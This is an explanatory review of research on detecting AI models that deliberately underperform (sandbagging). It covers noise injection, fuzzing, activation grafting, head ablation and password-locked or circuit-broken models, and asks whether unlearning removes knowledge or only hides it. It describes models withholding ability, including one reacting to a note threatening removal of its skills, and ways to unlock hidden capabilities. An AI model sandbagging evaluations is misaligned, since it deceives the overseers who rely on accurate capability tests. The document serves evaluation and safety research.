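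Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 makes 7. It saw only 30% of the possible sums during training. They found that the finished network turned each number into waves of five frequencies and combined them using standard rules of trigonometry. They then took earlier versions of the network and deleted everything from their output except the waves that this method uses. They called the error measured after this deletion the *restricted loss*.

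For roughly the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network only memorised, and deleting the rest of its output didn't help with new sums. Over the next 8,000 passes, its ordinary performance on new sums stayed terrible, but its restricted loss fell. The network was developing a general method of addition, but its memorised answers outweighed it in the output. The network then gradually lost the memorised answers, and its performance on new sums rose sharply.

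Late in that middle period, the network had a latent ability to add, which deleting the memorised part revealed. A test without the deletion would have suggested that it couldn't add. The early versions are a good control because the same deletion did not help them. But Nanda and colleagues knew what to keep only because they had studied the finished network, which a tester with a half-trained model could not do.

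Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found a way to remove memorised material without knowing how the general method works. They estimated how much small changes to a model's weights affect its average error over a large sample of data. Changing weights that store one memorised example may ruin the model's answer to that example but hardly affects the average, whereas changing weights that many inputs rely on consistently makes the model's answers worse. They therefore removed the parts of the weights that affected the average error least.

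They tried this on an image classifier that they had trained with random labels on a tenth of its pictures. The classifier could learn those labels only by memorising them. Before the edit, it gave the memorised label for 81.6% of these pictures and the true label for 10.5%. Afterwards, the figures were 3.5% and 66.5%. Its accuracy on new pictures also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%.

The classifier must already have been able to recognise most of these objects. The 66.5% is also almost exactly what the unedited classifier scored on new pictures, which we would expect if the memorised labels had been overriding an ordinary ability. However, the researchers had trained this classifier to give wrong answers to certain pictures, so it is more like a password-locked model than an ordinary one.

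Merullo and colleagues also edited OLMo 2, an ordinary language model with 7 billion weights. Before the edit, the model could recite almost all of a set of training passages word for word. Afterwards, it could recite 3.4%. The table shows how much of its original accuracy the model kept on other kinds of task.

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
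| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |

Memorised material was hiding very little reasoning ability in OLMo 2. The edited model did slightly better on some tests of logical reasoning and slightly worse on others, but it became much worse at mathematics. In one word problem about sheep, it followed the same steps as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

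## Can random damage expose an ability that a model withholds?

A tester who suspects a model of sandbagging usually doesn't know which heads or layers to remove. Noise injection avoids this problem by disturbing the whole model at once. Tice and colleagues, who presented the method at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, add random numbers to the weights and check whether the model's test score goes up.

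### How the test works

The tester first measures the unaltered model's score. They then draw random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, add one to each weight, and give the altered copy the same questions. Tice and colleagues usually tried 100 strengths of noise and repeated the series with five sets of random draws, which makes about 500 altered copies. They summarise the result as an improvement ratio:

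improvement ratio = best score of any copy / score of the unaltered model

If a model scores 40% and its best copy scores 60%, the ratio is 1.5. The unaltered model counts as one of the copies, so the ratio can't be less than 1.

The method assumes that a model already performing as well as it can will hardly improve when noise is added to its weights, because random changes are much more likely to do harm than good. A sandbagging model must also respond to the cue for underperforming and avoid the right answer. If noise disrupts this behavior while leaving the ability mostly intact, the score will rise. Stronger noise then damages the ability too, and the score falls again.

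Noise could damage the hidden ability before it disrupts the sandbagging. Tice and colleagues accept that harder tasks, such as programming, may depend on more fragile abilities. But the method is simple, since it needs only permission to change the weights and no correct answers to train on. The computing for all their experiments cost about $2,600.

### Three kinds of sandbagging

In most of the experiments, Tice and colleagues told the models to underperform. They asked Llama 3 and Mistral 7B to get about three-quarters of multiple-choice questions wrong. They asked the Phi-3 models to get the vast majority wrong, and told them that the future of humanity depended on it. They also tested two password-locked models without their passwords.

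Mistral Large was prompted to do its best and had no instruction to underperform. But according to a note among its files, the developers would remove its knowledge of arithmetic if it scored above 5%.

The table shows some of the results. The "ordinary" ratio is for the same model when it instead had a normal prompt, the password, or a note that low scores would be penalised.

| Model and test | Why it underperformed | Ordinary ratio | Sandbagging ratio |
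|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, hazardous knowledge | Instruction | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Instruction | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama 3 8B, maths | Instruction | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Mistral 7B, maths | Instruction | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| Mistral 7B, hazardous knowledge | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, maths | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, maths | Note in its files | 1.08 | 1.52 |

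Across the experiments, the highest average ratio for an ordinary model was 1.143 and the lowest for a sandbagging model was 1.178. Tice and colleagues also trained a small program to distinguish the two kinds of model using only the ratio. Each time, they left one model out of the training and tested the program on that model. It was right 96.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a simpler program that used a linear rule.

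### The guessing problem

A model can have a high ratio without recovering any ability. Suppose a model told to answer wrongly scores 5% on four-option questions. If noise makes it choose letters at random, its score will rise to 25%, a ratio of 5. The original score was already good evidence of a hidden ability because it was far below chance, and the rise to 25% adds no further evidence.

Guessing scores 25% on four-option questions, so it can explain any ratio up to 25% divided by the starting score. Tice and colleagues report their main results as ratios, without the underlying scores, so it is often unclear whether guessing is enough to explain them. The locked Mistral 7B had a ratio of 3.12, which guessing could produce if the model started at 8% or below. Llama 3 had a ratio of 1.21 on a test of yes-or-no questions, where guessing scores 50%, so guessing could explain that ratio if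 the model started at 41% or below.

Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29 is harder to explain by guessing, because the model would have had to start at about 2.4% for guessing to raise its score that much. Its starting score can't have been much above 9.7%, because its best copy would then have scored more than 100%. If it started at 7%, its best copy scored 72%, which would be a real recovery.

Taking the best copy makes the problem worse. If 100 copies each guessed the answers to the same 100 questions, luck alone would probably give a model that started at 25% a ratio of about 1.4.

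High starting scores also limit the ratios of ordinary models. A model that scores 90% can't have a ratio above 1.11, however much the noise helps it. The fairest comparison for a sandbagging model would be a model that scores equally badly because it doesn't know the subject. Tice and colleagues instead compared each sandbagging model with the same model at its best, so some of the separation between the two groups is probably due to this limit.

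Guessing is mostly not a problem for the maths results, because the model has to produce a number and will almost never guess the right one. Mistral Large is the clearest case. If each of its answers had a two-thirds chance of being right, a copy would get all 30 right about once in 190,000 tries. Two copies did so, which can't plausibly be luck even with 500 attempts. The result for the locked DeepSeek model is less convincing, because a rise from 2% to 10% is also a ratio of 5, and because its ratio varied a lot between experiments, with a standard error of 1.7.

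The method also looks less reliable on maths. A single series of noise strengths beat the best ordinary ratio 96% of the time on school science, but only 58% on maths. This could be because guessing doesn't help on maths, or because a long calculation is easier to disrupt than a one-letter answer.

In one multiple-choice experiment, Tice and colleagues told Llama 3 to get at most a certain percentage of science questions right, and tried ten different limits. Llama scored about 75% when it was doing its best. At every limit below 70%, noise improved its score by more than 10%. If Llama scored close to the higher limits, guessing would have lowered its score, so guessing can't fully explain the improvement there. Part of it could still come from picking the best copy.

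### Noise can help ordinary models too

*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) casts doubt on the assumption that noise hardly improves a model that isn't withholding ability. Gan and Isola made many randomly altered copies of ordinary models, kept those that did best on a task, and combined their answers by voting. This worked about as well as some standard methods of further training. In small models, hardly any nearby settings of the weights were better for a given task, but in large, well-trained models a substantial fraction were.

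If so, a large model could have a high improvement ratio without hiding anything. Tice and colleagues didn't see this in their one ordinary 70-billion-weight model, whose ratios were between 1.00 and 1.05, but they tested few large models.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tested 300 altered copies of each of 18 models, then retested the best 20 of each on new questions. On grade-school maths, 12 of the models had copies that still beat the original. But on average only about four of the 20 did, so most of the apparent improvements were luck. The improvement ratio doesn't correct for this luck, because it uses the same questions to choose the best copy and to score it.

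*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) left the model's weights unchanged and instead added a fixed set of random numbers to its scores for the possible next tokens. Choosing the best versions and letting them vote still improved performance substantially. Some of the benefit of noise may therefore come from selection and voting, though the experiment doesn't rule out that altering the weights can also bring real improvements. Taylor and colleagues also found that noise sometimes raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging.

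### What does the noise disrupt?

An independent reproduction, *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, used a different model, the small Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights. The experimenter gave it 350 grade-school maths problems and told it to be much less capable than normal. They then tried ten sets of random numbers, each at five strengths. Some sets restored the model's performance and others didn't. Sometimes a little noise lowered the score, but more of the same noise raised it.

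The model underperformed most often by writing down an answer without working through the problem. Copies got more problems right if they did this less often. The noise seems mainly to have made the model work through problems step by step again. The model had withheld an ability in the sense that it could solve the problems under a normal prompt, but the suppression was quite shallow.

Mistral Large's sandbagging was also fragile. When Tice and colleagues deleted a phrase in its prompt mentioning that somebody was monitoring its answers, the model returned to full performance without any noise. The two copies that got every problem right did not mention the note's incentives in their written reasoning. Noise may therefore have worked by making the model less responsive to one part of a long prompt. The noise still exposed an ability the model was withholding, but this doesn't show that noise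 would work against suppression trained into the weights.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing a model means adding noise to its weights or activations. The term comes from software engineering, where it means feeding a program random inputs to find bugs. In 2024 Joshua Clymer, Caden Juang and Severin Field tested several ways of identifying which of two models had been trained to misbehave, even though both gave the same answers, and fuzzing worked best.

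In *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* (2025), Fabien Roger, who also worked with Tice, added noise to the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model at the seventh of its 28 layers. One experiment tested whether the model would be honest about why it chose an answer. The prompt contained solved multiplication problems with a square next to each right answer, followed by a problem with the square next to a wrong answer. The model usually chose that wrong answer. When asked why, it rarely mentioned the square, but it did so more often when noise was added.

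Roger also told the model to answer maths questions like a toddler who always makes mistakes. Noise clearly helped the model answer correctly when it had to respond immediately. The noise helped only moderately when the model could reason first, partly because step-by-step reasoning already tended to override the instruction.

A password-locked model was much harder to unlock with noise. Roger gave it 32 competition maths problems without the password. When the model always chose the most probable next token, noise didn't help. When it sampled its answers at random, the best of 100 noise patterns helped only a little. He then tried using noise to produce good answers for further training, but that didn't work. The ability was still there, since a commenter reported raising a locked maths model from 3% to 23% with a change found by deliberate search.

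Another commenter suggested that deceiving is more complicated than answering honestly, so anything that impairs a model should make it more truthful, but warned that on very complex tasks the ability might fail long before the deception did. That warning fits Roger's results fairly well, because noise worked best on short answers. Roger called the evidence so far lukewarm and was especially pessimistic about drawing out long, complex behaviour.

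### Later tests on locked models

Two tests in 2026 also found that noise restored little of the hidden ability in password-locked models. In August, Le and colleagues tested noise on 11 of these models and recovered between 0% and 3% of the gap between suppressed and honest accuracy. In November, Niyigaba and colleagues tested it on two locked versions of Mistral. Both averaged about 15.5% with noise, although more targeted methods brought each above 50%.

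Differences in scoring explain some of the apparent conflict between these results and the ratios of 3.12 and 5 that Tice and colleagues reported for locked models. Suppose a locked model scores 2% without its password and 100% with it, and noise raises the locked score to 5%. The improvement ratio is 2.5, but the recovery is only 3%. Tice and colleagues also reported the best result from many copies, whereas Niyigaba and colleagues averaged five trials. The results for locked Mistral models may not conflict at all, because guessing alone could account for the ratio of 3.12.

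The August test is also weaker evidence against noise than it looks. Le and colleagues trained their models to choose wrong answers without the password, and scored them by which option letter they gave the highest probability. The largest Qwen2.5 model, with 32 billion weights, scored 98 percentage points lower without the password, so its locked score was at most 2%. If noise had made it guess at random, its score would have risen to about 25% and the recovery would have been at least 23%, but the recovery was zero. The noise was probably too weak to change many answers, let alone break the lock. Le and colleagues don't say how strong it was or how many random draws they tried.

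How researchers make a model underperform also seems to matter. Niyigaba and colleagues had much better results with models that they had only told to underperform. The table shows accuracy on four-option science questions, averaged over five trials. The team chose the noise strength using separate questions.

| Model | Suppressed score | Score with noise | Standard deviation between trials |
|---|---|---|---|
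| Mistral 24B | 16.5% | 45.5% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 17.8% | 74.7% | 11.7 points |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.5% | 53.3% | 14.9 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.5% | 30.3% | 30.3 points |

Qwen3's result is some of the best evidence for noise injection, because 74.7% is far above chance and is an average, not the score of one lucky copy. Llama's average is close to chance, but its scores were too spread out to come from guessing. Five scores with that average and standard deviation must include at least one of about 60%. Noise apparently restored much of Llama's ability in at least one trial and little or none in others. But noise is not reliable even against instructions, since it slightly lowered GPT-OSS's average score on two other tests.

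A trained lock may be harder to break than an instruction because only a large change in the model's activations releases it. When Le and colleagues gradually moved one locked model's activations towards their honest values along a single direction, its accuracy stayed low until about 60% of the way. Random noise spreads its effect over thousands of directions, so it may move the activations very little along that one.

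Niyigaba and colleagues also tested two Mistral models with a tougher lock, made by circuit-breaking. This is further training that pushes a model's internal activations away from their original values, here whenever the password is missing. Tan and colleagues explain that such a lock acts at every layer in a band across the middle of the model, so disrupting it at one layer isn't enough. With noise, the two models averaged 0% and 0.1%, so far below chance that they probably weren't giving usable answers.

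A fairly easy experiment could measure how much ability noise can recover from models with ordinary password locks. Someone could run the full range of noise strengths on the 11 models that Le and colleagues built, choose the copies that score best on one set of questions, and report their actual scores on another.

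## Can targeted edits restore an ability that a model withholds?

Noise disturbs the whole model, and it restored little of the hidden ability in most password-locked models. A tester who can read and change a model's activations can instead look for what suppresses the ability and edit only that.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), an early comparison of elicitation methods by Felix Hofstätter and colleagues, tested ways to draw out the hidden abilities of password-locked and circuit-broken models. Activation steering, a targeted edit that adds a fixed amount of some direction to the activations while the model runs, failed. Fine-tuning worked and prompting sometimes did, and the researchers recommended fine-tuning wherever possible.

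Fine-tuning is sensible for a developer who only wants the model's full performance. But it needs correct answers to train on and can teach the model something new. It also reveals little about where in the model the suppression happens.

### Reference-grafting

Le and colleagues argued that steering had failed because it was the wrong kind of edit. Their alternative, reference-grafting, sets an activation's component along the direction to t\*, the amount typical of honest answers, instead of adding a fixed amount. They find the direction and t\* at each layer by comparing the locked model's activations on about 40 questions with and without its password. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, had already used this kind of edit to control refusals, including in models where ablating the direction alone produced incoherent text.

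Editing too many layers can damage the model. Le and colleagues therefore search for up to five layers where the edits bring the locked model's answer probabilities closest to its honest ones. In Llama 3 8B, editing the chosen layers closed 100% of the gap between suppressed and honest accuracy. Editing the same number of randomly chosen layers closed 74% of the gap, and editing every candidate layer closed only 45%.

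They tested the method on eleven password-locked models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On new questions, grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the gap, about as much as fine-tuning did. The same kind of edit along a random direction recovered at most 1%. Once they had chosen the layers, two pairs of answers were enough to find a direction that recovered 97% of the gap in the smallest model.

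### When ablation falls short

Finding the right direction isn't enough, because the edit also has to set the right value. In the smallest model, the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5, the suppressed value was −28 and the honest one +68, a distance of 96. When Le and colleagues moved the value gradually from one to the other, accuracy rose steeply around 61% of the way along. The lock therefore works like a switch, which flips at about

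−28 + 0.61 × 96 ≈ +31

Ablating the direction sets the value to 0, which is only 29% of the way from the suppressed value to the honest one and well short of the switch. Ablation recovered just 26% of the gap, while setting the value to +68 recovered nearly all of it. Steering can fail for the same reason. Adding 30 to −28 gives +2, which still leaves the model locked. Adding enough would get past the switch, but a tester wouldn't know the amount in advance.

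The table shows how much of the gap each method recovered in five of the eleven models, averaged over several versions of each. The figure for ablation in the smallest model is 34% here because it varied a lot between versions.

| Locked model | Grafting | Fine-tuning | Ablating the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 98% | 102% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 94% | 100% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 92% | 68% |
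| Gemma 2 2B | 98% | 90% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 101% |

Ablation fully restored the withheld ability in the largest Gemma model but had almost no effect on the largest Qwen model, although both withheld it through the same kind of mechanism. A tester who tried only ablation might have concluded that the Qwen model had no hidden ability. Ablation sets a value inside the model to zero, which works only if the model stops withholding the ability at zero. An unchanged score after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden ability.

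The switch may not explain every failure of ablation. Le and colleagues traced the switch in detail in the smallest model. Across all eleven models, the size of the honest value only weakly predicted how well ablation worked.

### Other kinds of suppression

When Le and colleagues used an instruction to make a model underperform, the honest value was usually close to 0, so ablation (setting the value to 0) had about the same effect as grafting (replacing it with the honest value). The edit recovered 85% to 102% of the performance gap in two models, but only 24% in Llama 2 7B.

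Le and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train three models to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. These models had no password and had to recognise evaluations worded differently from those in training. Grafting still recovered 95% to 101% of the gap. This setup is more like sandbagging that a model might pick up in ordinary training, but the researchers still chose to reward wrong answers. They leave open whether a fixed edit could turn off sandbagging that arose on its own.

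The method is less reliable when the model has to write more than a single letter. Le and colleagues trained another set of models to underperform while writing freely, which spread the suppression over many tokens. In three of the four models, they found no edit that both restored the ability and kept the text fluent. On programming tasks, grafting recovered 92% to 105% of the gap in three models that specialise in code. In a general-purpose model, it recovered 39% and lowered the score with the password by 22 percentage points.

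Le and colleagues also tried the method on locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues released. It closed 99% and 94% of the gap in two versions of Mistral, but only 44% in Gemma 2 9B. So activation edits can work on the models where they had seemed ineffective, at least on multiple-choice questions, though fine-tuning is still the safer choice.

A direction found with one subject often works for another. Le and colleagues found a direction using grade-school science questions, and it unlocked hazardous biology knowledge in a model that was withholding both. The direction seems to represent withholding in general, not a particular subject. But directions don't transfer between kinds of suppression. A direction taken from a model that was following an instruction to withhold answers recovered about 0% of the performance gap in a model fine-tuned to withhold them.

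### Where an edit has to go

Tan and colleagues then asked why an edit works at one layer and fails at another. They propose a causal model in which early layers process the prompt and write the suppression onto one direction of the residual stream, and a later layer reads that direction and determines the model's answer.

They compare this to an exam paper with a sticky note telling the candidate to fail. Removing the note helps only if nobody puts it back and the candidate hasn't answered yet. Similarly, a single edit should work only after the last layer that writes the suppression and before the model starts committing to an answer. Before that window, later layers write the suppression back, and after it, the wrong answer is already in a part of the residual stream that the edit doesn't change.

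Tan and colleagues tested targeted edits on 33 versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B that underperformed because of an instruction, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Editing a single layer recovered at least 70% of the lost performance in 28 of the 33, with a median recovery of 96%. When they reused the same directions and layers on a second science test, 25 versions reached the 70% threshold and the median fell to 82%.

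In one fine-tuned Llama model, a single edit worked at any layer from 11 to 19. Layer 15 wrote the suppression most strongly, and the model committed to an answer at about layer 22. In one of the Qwen models, the best single edit recovered only 44% of the gap, while editing every candidate layer recovered 95%. That model started committing to an answer at about layer 24, but its layers kept writing the suppression up to layer 26, so no single edit could come after all the suppression was written and before the model began to commit.

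The evidence about writing is stronger than the evidence about committing. The layer with the strongest write predicts well where an edit will work best, with a correlation of 0.84 across the 33 models. To locate the commit, Tan and colleagues look for the layer where the activations start to cluster by answer letter. In the three fine-tuned Mistral models that a single edit unlocked, this method placed the commit at layer 16 or 19, but the best edits were at layers 27, 28 and 30. According to the rule, those edits should have been much too late to work. Either the method gives the wrong layer for these models or the rule is incomplete.

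### Circuit-broken models

Tan and colleagues built 15 models by training an ordinary password lock and then adding circuit-breaking, which disturbs the activations in every middle layer when the password is absent. A single edit failed to restore the withheld ability in any of the 15, with a median recovery of 2%.

As a result, each of these layers changes the whole activation, including the part that carries the answer. Writing and committing happen together, so an edit can't be made between them, and the next layer disrupts any repair. Le and colleagues tried a more elaborate edit that closely reproduced the honest activations, but it recovered at most 2% of the gap, and even fine-tuning recovered at most 19%.

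The models still had the ability, because they performed well when given the password. Le and colleagues had also stored the changes made by circuit-breaking as a separate set of weights, and removing that set returned the model to an ordinary password lock. Removal worked very well, but only because they knew exactly which weights to remove.

Edits to circuit-broken models can also look more successful than they are. Le and colleagues tested grafting on one that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, and it seemed to recover 89% of the gap when measured by the probabilities of the answer letters. But when the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the recovery was only 35% when they counted just the coherent answers.

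Tan and colleagues did restore the full ability of their circuit-broken models with a method they call context grafting. For each token, an attention head stores a *key*, which determines how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and a *value*, which is the information they copy from it. They saved the keys and values that the password produces, then inserted them at every layer while the model processed a question without the password. Recovery was 100% for both ordinary and circuit-broken locks.

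Tan and colleagues prove that inserting those numbers has the same effect as putting the password in the prompt, so the method is little use to a tester who doesn't have the password. But the password didn't need to be right. The real one was DEPLOYMENT-7731 between two vertical bars, and DEPLOYMENT-0000 between the bars worked just as well, as did a string with a completely different word. Leaving out the bars lowered recovery to between 60% and 70%. These models had apparently learned to respond to anything that looked roughly like a password, so a tester might unlock them by guessing the format.

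Some circuit-broken models are easier to unlock. Niyigaba and colleagues started a circuit-broken model's reply with a phrase that committed it to giving the correct answer. One version of Mistral then scored 60.8%, but another scored 25.4%, about the same as guessing.

### Ablating heads that lose their connections

Niyigaba and colleagues also tried removing parts of a model, using a method based on brain research. Some brain-imaging studies have found that coordination between brain regions changes when people lie. The researchers looked for a similar change among the attention heads of four models by giving each model the same questions under two prompts, one to answer honestly and one to answer wrongly.

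They treated two heads as connected if their outputs varied together across the questions, and kept the strongest quarter of possible connections in each condition. They then sorted the heads into groups that were closely connected when the model was honest, and counted each head's connections within its group.

Heads had fewer connections within their groups when the models were underperforming, across all four models and all four grouping methods. The average head lost connections to between 0.3% and 1.7% of the other heads. This effect is small, but it is larger than the effect of rewording the honest prompt, which never changed the figure by more than 0.24 percentage points.

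The researchers then ablated the heads that had lost the most connections. They also tested a trained variant, which starts with the same heads at zero and then learns a new output for each from four correct demonstrations. The table shows results for two of the models on MMLU exam questions and on ARC, a set of science questions.

| Model and test | No change | Random heads ablated | Chosen heads ablated | Trained variant |
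|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B, MMLU | 24.3% | 22.4% | 53.0% | 71.4% |
| Mistral 24B, ARC | 16.5% | 14.1% | 60.5% | 89.9% |
| Qwen3 32B, MMLU | 27.3% | 27.1% | 64.8% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3 32B, ARC | 17.8% | 16.9% | 81.5% | 89.1% |

Only the ablation results show the effect of removal by itself. The trained variant scores higher, but part of its gain comes from the training. When Niyigaba and colleagues trained random heads in the same way, Mistral's MMLU score still rose to 55.1%.

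The ablation experiment compared the chosen heads with three kinds of control: heads picked completely at random, random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set, and sets whose heads had similar numbers of connections to the chosen ones. In all 16 combinations of model and grouping method, ablating the chosen heads recovered more than the average for any of these controls.

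Honest accuracy never fell by more than 1.25 percentage points. This helps rule out the simpler explanation that the model improved because it lost heads that were interfering with the task, as sometimes happens in ordinary models. That should have raised honest accuracy too. The chosen heads seem to matter mainly when the model is underperforming.

Ablation also helped the other two models when the researchers combined it with simple prompting methods. Llama 3.3 70B scored 20.0% on MMLU with five worked examples in its prompt, 47.1% when the researchers also ablated the chosen heads, and 24.7% when they ablated random heads instead. GPT-OSS 20B scored 42.3% when the researchers wrote the start of its reply, and 59.3% when they also used ablation.

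The size of the benefit is less certain. In a separate test on 13,228 MMLU questions, ablation raised Mistral's score by 12 to 18 points, compared with 29 in the table. Ablation was also not always the best simple method. Qwen3 scored higher on MMLU with five worked examples and no ablation (73.0%) than with ablation alone.

Ablation did much less for models with trained locks. In password-locked and circuit-broken versions of Mistral, adding ablation to either prompting method raised the score by at most 1.4 points. The switch that Le and colleagues found may explain the difference. As Niyigaba and colleagues ablated more heads in models following an instruction, the activations moved steadily towards their honest values. Those values are often near 0 with an instruction, so removing heads could plausibly bring the activations there, but with a trained lock it may not move them far enough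 to reach the switch. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

### Doing without honest examples

Most of these methods need examples of the model answering honestly, which a tester may not have. Le and colleagues found that the examples can come from a harmless subject. A few honest answers to science questions were enough to recover about 90% of a model's hidden ability on hazardous topics, but only when the model was withholding its ability in science in the same way. Taylor and colleagues found a similar limit with fine-tuning. Training a model on tests where it was already doing its best did not restore its performance on tests where it was underperforming.

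A newer method needs correct answers but no examples of honest behaviour. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *Activation Flow*, start with a few questions whose answers they know. For each question, they set a target in which the correct letter scores clearly higher than the others. They then look for a single vector that, when added to the locked model's activations, moves the scores on all the questions towards their targets. These shifted activations replace the honest ones used in ordinary grafting, and the rest of the method is the same.

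With 40 labelled questions, this raised average accuracy on new questions in six locked models from 5% to 85%. Fine-tuning on the same questions reached 88%, and the honest models scored 92%. A tester with 40 correct answers could fine-tune the model instead, but an edit leaves less room for new learning because it consists of far fewer numbers. In Qwen2.5 7B, it has 3,584, compared with about 10 million for fine-tuning.

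A small edit can still teach a model the wrong thing. When Tan and colleagues fitted an edit to one labelled question, one model answered 65 of 100 new questions with that question's answer letter. Fitting the edit too closely to the 40 labelled questions cut average accuracy on new ones to 61%.

The new directions were almost at right angles to those found by comparing honest and suppressed runs. In two locked models, the direction from honest examples left accuracy at 3% or below, while the new one raised it to 72% and 82%. An edit can therefore unlock a model without reversing whatever locked it. A graft or ablation may fail only because the tester tried the wrong edit.

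## Does unlearning remove knowledge or hide it?

Researchers built the models in the last section to hide abilities, whereas unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. Experiments suggest that much of the targeted knowledge usually stays in the weights.

Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, attribute the demand for unlearning to privacy and copyright concerns. Models can memorise passages from copyrighted books, as well as personal data that people in Europe and California have a legal right to have deleted. Developers also try to unlearn hazardous knowledge, such as facts that would help someone make a biological weapon. The surest remedy is to train a new model without the unwanted text, but this is too expensive to repeat for every request.

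Unlearning methods instead adjust the existing model. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the unwanted text less likely. Preference optimisation treats the unwanted text as a bad answer, and makes smaller changes once the model is much less likely to produce it. Representation methods, such as RMU, scramble the model's activations when the unwanted topic comes up. Null-space methods allow only weight changes that should hardly affect other knowledge. Most methods also train the model on some material it should keep.

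Any of these could lower a test score in two ways. The training might destroy the stored knowledge, making the ability absent, or it might leave the knowledge in place and add something that keeps it out of the answers, making the ability latent. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal strictly. Suppose a model learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and then unlearned it. If the date is gone, the final weights should differ only by chance from those of a model that learned and then unlearned 1949 instead. Nobody can check this directly for a large model, so researchers look for traces of the old knowledge.

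### Neurons that hide an answer

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for these traces in individual neurons, by which they mean single numbers among a model's activations. They estimated each neuron's influence on an answer as

influence = activation × change in the answer's probability per unit of activation

If a neuron has an activation of 2, and slightly raising that activation increases the answer's probability at a rate of 0.03 per unit, the neuron's influence is 2 × 0.03 = +0.06. If raising it lowers the probability at the same rate, the influence is −0.06.

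When unlearning destroys a fact, the neurons that supported the right answer should lose their positive influence. If they keep most of it while other neurons gain negative influence, those other neurons are cancelling support for the right answer that the model still produces. Yang and colleagues call the cancelling neurons "spurious unlearning neurons".

Researchers unlearned facts about celebrities from Llama 3.2. With most methods, negative influence grew considerably more than positive influence fell. In one variant of gradient ascent that they examined more closely, positive influence fell only in the last layers. The new negative influence was mainly in the parts of the attention heads that determine which tokens attend to which, so the model may have stopped connecting a celebrity's name with the rest of the question.

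These influences are only estimates, because they describe the effect of a tiny change in one neuron. Yang and colleagues also ran a simpler test on the same model, checking whether its intermediate layers favoured the right answer over a randomly chosen wrong one. A model that had lost the facts would favour the right answer half the time, but in layers 18 to 27 this model did so only about 20% of the time. It must still have distinguished right answers from wrong ones to score so far below chance.

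Retraining brought many of the facts back. Yang and colleagues retrained unlearned models on a tenth of the forgotten set, then tested them on questions from the rest that they had previously got wrong. The retrained Llama models answered between 18% and 68% of these questions correctly, depending on which of six existing unlearning methods had been used. Guessing among the three options would give 33%, and models from four of the six methods beat that. After retraining on 1,000 unrelated instructions instead, the models answered between 14% and 33% correctly, which could all be guessing.

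They then added a penalty for new negative influence to the gradient ascent variant they had examined. Recovery after retraining on a tenth of the facts fell from 48% to 15%, and the intermediate layers favoured the right answer about half the time, as expected if the facts were gone. Preventing the model from building suppressors seems to have made unlearning remove more of the knowledge.

Hiding and removal may also be stages of the same process. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) describes models made by blending the original model's weights with those of the unlearned version. As the unlearned version's share increased, the models first stopped reciting the unwanted text and only later lost the ability to answer questions about it. A developer who ends unlearning as soon as the recitation stops may therefore have removed very little knowledge.

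### Recovery by rounding

Developers often quantize a model, storing its weights at lower precision, to make it cheaper to run. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that this can undo unlearning. They made models unlearn either the Harry Potter books or a set of BBC news articles, then quantized them to 4 bits, rounding each weight to one of 16 values. With unlearning methods that also protect other knowledge, the models kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge before quantization and 83% after.

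The table shows how closely the models' continuations of Harry Potter passages matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100. To protect other knowledge, each unlearned model was either also trained on other text or penalized when its predictions on that text drifted from the original model's.

| Model | Before rounding | After rounding to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | 13.6 |
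| Gradient ascent, more training | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, drift penalty | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| Preference optimisation, more training | 0.4 | 66.0 |
| Preference optimisation, drift penalty | 12.4 | 70.9 |

The retrained model serves as a control, and rounding did not raise its score, so rounding doesn't give a model knowledge of Harry Potter. Before rounding, the two models with a drift penalty were almost indistinguishable from the retrained model, but they could still recite much of the books once rounded. Rounding undid much less of the unlearning in the first version of gradient ascent.

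Suppose, for example, that a weight is 0.42 in the original model and unlearning changes it to 0.44. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, both values become 0.4 and the change disappears. At 8 bits the rounding step is 16 times smaller, or 0.00625, so the two values stay different and the change survives. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that rounding to 8 bits made little difference. Unlearning usually changes the weights only slightly because larger changes would damage the rest of the model.

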